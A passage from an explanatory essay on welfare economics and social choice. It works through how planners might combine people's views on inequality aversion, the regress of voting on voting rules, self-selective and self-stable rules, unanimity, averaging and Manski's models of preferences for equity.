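Researchers can't ask about every pair of people, so they use a formula to fill the gaps. The isoelastic formula fits the British answers well at both ends of the scale but less well in the middle. For a gain from 6 to 7, the median answer was 69 and the formula gives 59. The formula also gives weights for gains from below 2, which Layard and Oparina didn't ask about because few people report such low levels and respondents might find them hard to imagine. These weights grow without limit as life satisfaction approaches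 0, so a planner who used them would give almost unlimited priority to the few people at the very bottom.

A formula can also exclude some views altogether. Some Dutch respondents might prefer Programme B even when it adds only 2 years for the less healthy group and 3 for the other, although Programme A would give both groups more. Robson and colleagues classify such people as egalitarians, but no value of the isoelastic parameter can represent their choices.

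Analysts also have to decide how to combine many answers into one number. Layard and Oparina use the median. In *Who Should Get Money?*, the analysis plan for their follow-up, Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) also chose the median, after weighting the sample to resemble the American population. They planned to report further estimates that adjust the answers of people who seemed careless, confused or unsure. These estimates may give a better picture of what people think, but they will partly reflect the researchers' predictions of what those people would have said with more care.

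Such decisions can change what a planner does. In the three-person example, the choice switches from Policy A to Policy B when α is about 0.44. If we treat the three people's utilities as life satisfaction, Layard and Oparina's alternative estimates lead to different policies:

| Treatment of the British answers | α for life satisfaction | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Median, leaving out answers of zero | 0.48 | B |
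| Median, keeping answers of zero | 0.42 | A |
| Median, including the fixed step from 2 to 3 | 0.39 | A |
| Mean instead of median | 0.62 | B |
| Median among people who found the questions completely clear | 0.61 | B |

Layard and Oparina have sensible reasons for their main estimate. For example, they leave out answers of zero because the logarithm of zero is undefined. But someone who answered zero may have meant that helping a very satisfied person has no value at all, and leaving that answer out affects whether the planner chooses A or B.

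## If people disagree about the rule, how can their views be combined?

A survey may show which aggregation rule each person favours, but a planner can follow only one. If the answers differ, someone has to supply a second-order rule for combining them. Manski concludes that welfare economics probably can't rest entirely on people's own preferences. Asking people about the second-order rule doesn't solve the problem, because they may disagree about that too.

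### Voting on the voting rule

Suppose ten people are choosing between three tax plans, a, b and c:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 3 | a | c | b |
| 4 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

Three scoring rules select three different plans:

| Rule | Points for a | Points for b | Points for c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 5 | 4 | 1 | a |
| Borda | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | b |
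| Antiplurality | 5 | 7 | 8 | c |

The ten people might then vote on which rule to use. If they care only about the tax plan they will get, their new ballots will be the old ones with each plan replaced by the rule that selects it. The two who rank the plans a, b, c, for example, will rank the rules plurality, Borda, antiplurality. Plurality will therefore select plurality, Borda will select Borda, and antiplurality will select antiplurality. The same would happen in a vote on how to choose the rule, and in every vote above that.

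Changing one ballot can end the regress. If the person who ranks the plans c, b, a switches to a, c, b, then plurality and Borda both select a, while antiplurality still selects c. In a vote on the rules, six people want one of the two rules that select a, and four want antiplurality.

- If they count this vote by Borda's method, antiplurality gets 4 points and the other two rules share 11, so at least one of them beats it.
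- If they count it by antiplurality, that rule has six last places while the other two share four, so it loses again.
- If they count it by plurality, it loses as long as at least five of the six agree on which of the other two to put first.

Every method then leads to plan a, and the group no longer needs to decide between them.

In a very large group where each person is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, at least two of the three rules disagree in about 46.5% of cases. All three disagree, as they do on the original ballots, in only 1.8% of cases, and the regress can end in the other 98.2%. If we treat every division of the voters among the six rankings as equally likely, the regress can end in 98.8% of cases.

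Real preferences aren't random, however, and anyone who hoped for a neutral result should worry about how the regress ends. When the three rules lead to only two plans between them, the only plan that all three can end up selecting is the one a majority prefers to the other. Voting on rules at successive levels therefore gives the same result as a majority vote between the two plans. Someone who favoured antiplurality because it protects people from their worst outcome has no reason to accept that result, and somebody also had to choose which three rules people could vote on.

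### Rules that always choose themselves

All three rules select themselves on the original ballots, so we can't use this test to choose among them. *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions* (Koray and Slinko, 2006) gives an example with 19 voters in which four rules each select a different option, yet each also selects itself: Borda, plurality, Condorcet's majority rule, and a run-off between the two options with the most first places.

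A stricter test requires a rule to select itself whatever people's preferences are and whichever other rules it competes with. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, found that among rules that treat all options alike and select any option that everyone ranks first, only dictatorships pass. A dictatorship passes because no other rule could give the dictator a better result. Koray proved that the others fail by showing that any rule that passes must satisfy Arrow's independence condition.

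Koray and Slinko show how Borda can fail to select itself. Two people rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, b gets 9 points and a gets 8, so Borda selects b. Suppose the only alternative to Borda is to let the first person decide everything, which would produce a. Two of the three people prefer a to b, so if they all use Borda to choose between the two rules, they adopt the dictatorship.

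Koray and Slinko think the test is too demanding, because a rule has to beat competitors that no society would consider. They suggest that a constitution could first exclude inefficient rules, which sometimes select an option when everyone prefers another. Some rules other than dictatorship then pass the test. This restriction is sensible, but it wouldn't help the ten voters, because each of the three plans is somebody's favourite, so none is inefficient. A stronger restriction might settle their dispute, but they would have to agree on it first.

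The theorem also assumes that people judge rules only by their results. Koray and Slinko mention work by Houy in which people judge the rules themselves, so someone might object to a dictatorship even while benefiting from it. Such judgments are closer to what we usually mean by views about fairness. They make self-serving votes less of a problem, but people with different principles will still rank the rules differently.

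### Rules that survive a vote to replace them

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, study which rules would last once a group adopted them. The group votes on whether to make a change or keep things as they are, and a rule is the number of votes a change requires. Members choose this number before they know what the proposals will be, knowing only how likely each member is to favour a change. A rule is self-stable if no other rule could get enough votes, under the existing rule, to replace it.

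When everyone is equally likely to favour changes and the number of voters is odd, simple majority rule is the only self-stable rule. This is true even in a very conservative group whose members each have a 1% chance of supporting any change. They would all prefer simple majority to a higher threshold because it lets the larger part win whenever the group splits, and each member is more likely to be in the larger part than in the smaller.

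Less uniform groups may have no self-stable rule. In one of Barbera and Jackson's examples, three of five people have a 1/2 chance of favouring a change, the fourth has a 3/8 chance and the fifth a 3/16 chance. The first three would like a change to require two votes, the fourth would like three and the fifth four. Under majority rule, the first three can lower the requirement from three votes to two. The fourth and fifth can then raise it back to three, because two votes are now enough. The other possible requirements don't last either, because everyone wants to move away from one vote or five, and four people would vote to lower a four-vote requirement to three.

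Many constitutions have a separate rule for amendments. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions is always self-stable if amending it requires unanimity, meaning that no alternative rule would get enough votes to replace it. A two-thirds requirement for amendments may not be enough. Suppose 11 of 16 people are almost certain to favour changes and the other five are almost certain to oppose them. The 11 would like to lower the requirement for ordinary decisions from nine votes to six, and they could do so because they make up more than two-thirds of the group.

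An amendment rule can also be too weak. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4%, too little to approve a school bond even under the new rule.

Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, doubts that amendment rules offer much protection, because people who control budgets, appointments and emergency powers can make them meaningless. Gafni also drops Barbera and Jackson's assumption that every vote counts equally. Suppose five people use majority rule, and each is equally likely to be for or against any proposal, independently of the others. Each gets the result they want 69% of the time. But three of them could vote to count only their own votes from then on, which would raise that figure to 75% for each of them and lower it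 to 50% for the other two. Gafni proves that in this setting, if people who are indifferent about a replacement may vote for it, only a dictatorship is sure to survive.

These warnings are useful to anyone designing an institution, but a planner can't use them to determine which rule is right. Barbera and Jackson say they aren't trying to identify the best constitution. Requiring unanimity for amendments protects majority rule because any one person can block a change, but it would protect many worse rules equally well.

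### Unanimous agreement on a constitution

In 1962 the economists Buchanan and Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent*, asked how a society should choose the rule for choosing its rules. They answered that everyone has to agree on the constitution, which can then allow majorities or other groups to make later decisions. If everyone agrees on the constitution, society doesn't need a further rule to settle disagreements about it.

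They thought people were more likely to agree on a constitution than on a particular tax, because people can't foresee which side of future votes they will be on. Even a selfish person then has a reason to choose rules that are tolerable for either side. This resembles the veil of ignorance, except that these are real people who are actually uncertain about their future positions.

Each person weighs two costs. If decisions require few votes, others may impose harmful ones. If they require many, reaching a decision takes more time and bargaining. As an illustration, suppose a rule requires a share q of the votes and a person expects a total cost of

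h(1 − q)² + dq²,

where h measures how much harm others could do and d how costly it is to reach agreement. The cost is lowest at q = h/(h + d). Someone with h equal to d prefers a threshold of 50%, while someone with four times as much to fear from others prefers 80%.

People in a small religious minority may have good reason to expect a high h for as long as they live. Even in more ordinary cases, uncertainty about the future doesn't guarantee agreement. In Barbera and Jackson's example, none of the five people knew how they would vote, yet they wanted three different thresholds.

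Requiring unanimity also favours whatever rule is already in place. Rae (1975) argues that decisions by universal consent are logically impossible, because everybody is inevitably vulnerable to the authority of others. Suppose nine people want to replace an existing rule and the tenth refuses. If the group requires unanimity, the nine have to live under a rule they reject. A person who does well under present arrangements can hold out for concessions, while someone who urgently needs a change can't wait. Buchanan and Tullock offer a convincing reason to adopt what everyone agrees on, but when people disagree, the unanimity requirement is itself a second-order rule.

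### Averaging people's answers

Surveys seem to offer an easier method, since an analyst can turn people's views into numbers and average them. The three people in the earlier example named inequality aversion parameters for utility (α) of 0, 0.3 and 2. A small gain to someone at utility 1 counts 10^α times as much as the same gain to someone at utility 10, so their weights are 1, 2 and 100. The table shows several reasonable ways to combine their views, and the last column gives the resulting choice between Policy A (utilities of 10, 6 and 1) and Policy B (utilities of 6, 5 and 4).

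| What the analyst calculates | Weight on the worse-off person's gain | Equivalent α | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three values of α | 5.8 | 0.77 | B |
| Mean weight on the worse-off person, relative to the better-off | 34.3 | 1.54 | B |
| Mean weight on the better-off person, relative to the worse-off | 2.0 | 0.30 | A |
| Median | 2.0 | 0.30 | A |

The second and third rows average the same opinions and differ only in whose gain the analyst counts as 1. If it is the better-off person's, the third respondent gives the worse-off person's gain a weight of 100, which dominates the average. If it is the worse-off person's, the same respondent gives the better-off person's gain a weight of 0.01, which is close to 0.

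People can also pull the mean toward their own view by exaggerating. If the third person said 20 instead of 2, the mean α would rise to 6.8, but the median would stay at 0.3. The median would also win a majority vote against any other value if everyone prefers values of α closer to their own. That gives people who already accept majority rule a good reason to use it. But the third person, who gets only 1 under Policy A, could reply that the rule was supposed to protect the minority from a majority's opinion about sacrificing them.

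Averaging also requires everyone's view to fit the same formula. Someone who thinks help should depend on effort, or that certain rights take priority over any total, has no α to report. The analyst can leave such people out or assign them the closest α, but either choice changes the result.

### Acting only where the rules agree

A more cautious planner could act only when every reasonable rule gives the same answer. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, reaches a similar position from a question in moral philosophy. Some philosophers hold that moral facts consist in what a group of well-informed, rational and impartial ideal advisers would prefer. If the advisers necessarily agree, there is nothing to combine, but Adler asks what follows if they can disagree.

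Adler allows the moral ranking to leave some options unranked, but requires it to respect unanimity, treat the advisers equally and satisfy Arrow's independence condition. If the advisers might have any combination of rankings of three or more options, the only method that satisfies these conditions is what Adler calls the Unanimity Rule. It ranks one option above another only if no adviser disagrees, so each adviser can block any verdict. If we limit how much advisers can disagree, other methods such as majority voting become possible. But adding two more conditions, one of which makes the ranking depend only on the order in which advisers put the options, again leaves only the Unanimity Rule.

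Amartya Sen has long defended incomplete rankings on practical grounds, since a planner can see that some policies are worse than others without knowing the best possible society. Economists have a simple test for identifying worse policies, called generalized Lorenz dominance. They list people's utilities from lowest to highest and keep a running total. The table shows these totals for the two familiar policies and a third, C.

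| Policy | Utilities | Lowest | Lowest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6, 10 | 1 | 7 | 17 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| C | 4, 6, 7 | 4 | 10 | 17 |

Policy C's running totals are never lower than those of A or B, and some are higher. Every isoelastic formula with a positive α therefore ranks C first. The plain sum ties C with A, and maximin ties C with B, but neither ranks anything above C. If C is available, people who disagree about α can still agree to choose it. The test doesn't rank A against B, because B's running totals start higher but A's end higher.

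A planner can settle more choices by ruling out some of the rules. The choice between A and B switches at α = 0.44, so if every reasonable value of α lies on the same side of that point, the remaining rules rank A and B the same way. A range from 0.3 to 0.6 includes values on both sides, so it doesn't settle the choice. Someone still has to choose the range, though this is easier than choosing a single number.

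The same problem affects the Lorenz test, which applies the transfer principle to utility. Many people reject that principle for income and may reject it for utility too. If the planner counts their views as reasonable, he or she can no longer rely on the test. If not, the planner has overruled much of the population before combining anyone's views.

A planner also can't always put off the choice. In the example with ten voters, there is no pair of tax plans that all three scoring rules rank the same way, but the government still has to collect taxes under some plan. Partial rankings are most useful for ruling out clearly bad options. When several options remain, the planner needs another way to choose, and in practice existing law often determines the choice.

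### Adding up preferences for equity

Manski explores a different approach, which puts people's views about equity into their utilities and adds those up. The earlier example of a scarce treatment was a simple version. In the full model, everyone has a basic option and the planner can offer a second one to a share p of the population, chosen at random. Each person's utility has three parts:

- what they gain from having the second option, if they receive the offer;
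- the value they place on more people having it;
- the cost to them of unequal access, which is proportional to p(1 − p), as before.

Suppose the average private gain is 0.2 for each person offered the option, the average value of breadth is 0.1 and the average cost of inequality is 0.8. Compared with offering the option to nobody, average utility changes by

0.2p + 0.1p − 0.8p(1 − p) = 0.3p − 0.8p(1 − p).

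At p = 0.5 this is −0.05, and at p = 0.8 it is +0.112. If there is enough for more than 62.5% of people, the planner should offer the option to as many as possible, and otherwise to nobody. Expanding access gradually would make matters worse until about 31% of people had it, and would improve them after that.

The model has an advantage over averaging people's favourite formulas, because it lets them care about equity to different degrees and in combination with other things. But it doesn't avoid the second-order problem, because the planner adds up everyone's preferences about equity, which is itself a rule for combining views. Suppose the average inequality cost of 0.8 comes from one person in five having a cost of 4 and everyone else having a cost of 0. At p = 0.5, the four-fifths who don't mind inequality would gain 0.15 on average from the offer, and the others would lose 0.85. The planner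 would withhold the option because a minority feels strongly, even though the majority would have won it in a vote.

A utilitarian may find that result acceptable, but someone who believes in maximin has a deeper objection. They think that no number of small gains to other people should outweigh the position of the worst off. Because the model adds up preferences, it treats this belief as a taste, a dislike of inequality with a certain strength, which enough small gains can outweigh.

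The result also depends on what kind of equality people want. In a second version of Manski's model, they care about equal access between two groups rather than between individuals. The penalty for inequality is proportional to the squared difference between the shares of each group offered the option. Suppose the groups are the same size, there is enough of the option for half the population, and the average private gain is 0.6 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. If nobody cared about equality, the planner would offer the option to everyone in the first group and no one in the second. With a penalty of 0.1 times the squared difference, the best policy is a compromise that offers it to 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, whereas the first version of the model led to an all-or-nothing policy. Manski points out that equal shares between groups would be compatible with extreme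 inequality within each group.

Some kinds of equality are incompatible. If a treatment works better in one group than in another, treating both groups at the same rate leads to unequal health. Manski cites a similar proof by Jeff Dominitz that if crime rates differ between racial groups, police searching for drugs can't equalize both the share of innocent people they detain and the share of guilty people they catch. Two people who say they want equity may therefore be asking for opposite policies, and anyone surveying them would have to find out which kind of equality each one means.

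### Does this count some things twice?

Critics often say that including such preferences counts some people's interests twice. Ronald Dworkin made the best-known version of this objection in 1977. If Ann wants a swimming pool, and Bob, who doesn't swim, wants her to have one, adding both preferences gives Ann's interest extra weight. The same worry applies to the earlier example of Ann's friends.

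A defender can answer that the planner counts Ann's pleasure and Bob's once each, because they are separate effects on separate people. The arithmetic is correct. In Manski's model, too, the private gain and the loss from unequal access are different parts of a person's utility. The charge is more convincing in three other situations.

A problem arises when the planner counts people's concern for others' benefits but not for their costs. Suppose a project would give Bob benefits worth $80 and cost him $100 in tax, and Ann values each dollar of benefit to him at 50 cents. Adding her $40 to his $80 gives $120, which makes the project look worthwhile. But if Ann cares about how well Bob does overall, she also cares about the tax. Bob then loses $20 overall, Ann loses the equivalent of $10, and the project is not worthwhile.

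Inequality can also enter both the utilities and the formula. Suppose the utilities for Policies A and B leave out people's distress at living in an unequal society, and including it lowers everyone's utility by 0.5 under A and by 0.1 under B. The value of α at which the choice switches from A to B then falls from 0.44 to about 0.16, so a planner using an α of 0.3 switches from A to B. This is fine if 0.3 expresses only a concern for people with low utility. But if the respondents who supplied the 0.3 also meant it to cover distress at inequality, the planner has counted that distress twice. A survey could avoid this by telling respondents whether the utilities already include that distress.

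In the remaining case, people hold moral opinions about the policies. Suppose a thousand people support Policy B because the third person badly needs help. The utilities already include that need. If the planner also adds a thousand units for the supporters' satisfaction at seeing justice done, the planner counts the need again, once for each supporter. The supporters themselves would probably find this strange. They think B is right because of what it does for the third person, and would think so even if fewer people agreed.

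Adler's distinction between self-interested and moral preferences helps here. On Adler's view, a preference bears on a person's well-being only if it is self-interested, and it is moral only if it is impartial. If one resident finds it miserable to walk past homeless people every day, that interest belongs in the sum, while another resident's view that society should give priority to the homeless is an opinion about the rule. Manski could object that a philosopher is again deciding which preferences count, and many people will have both kinds at once. But the distinction matters to the people themselves, because the first resident might be satisfied if the homeless moved to another city, and the second would not.

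A planner also faces a technical limit on how much can be included in utility. In Manski's model, people care about who has access to the option and not about one another's utilities, so the planner can calculate each person's utility separately. If people care about one another's utilities, each depends on the others. Suppose Ann's utility is 5 plus half of Bob's, and Bob's is 5 plus half of Ann's. Both are then 10. But if each adds all of the other's utility instead of half, Ann's must be 5 more than Bob's and Bob's 5 more than Ann's, which is impossible, so the planner would have no utilities to add up.
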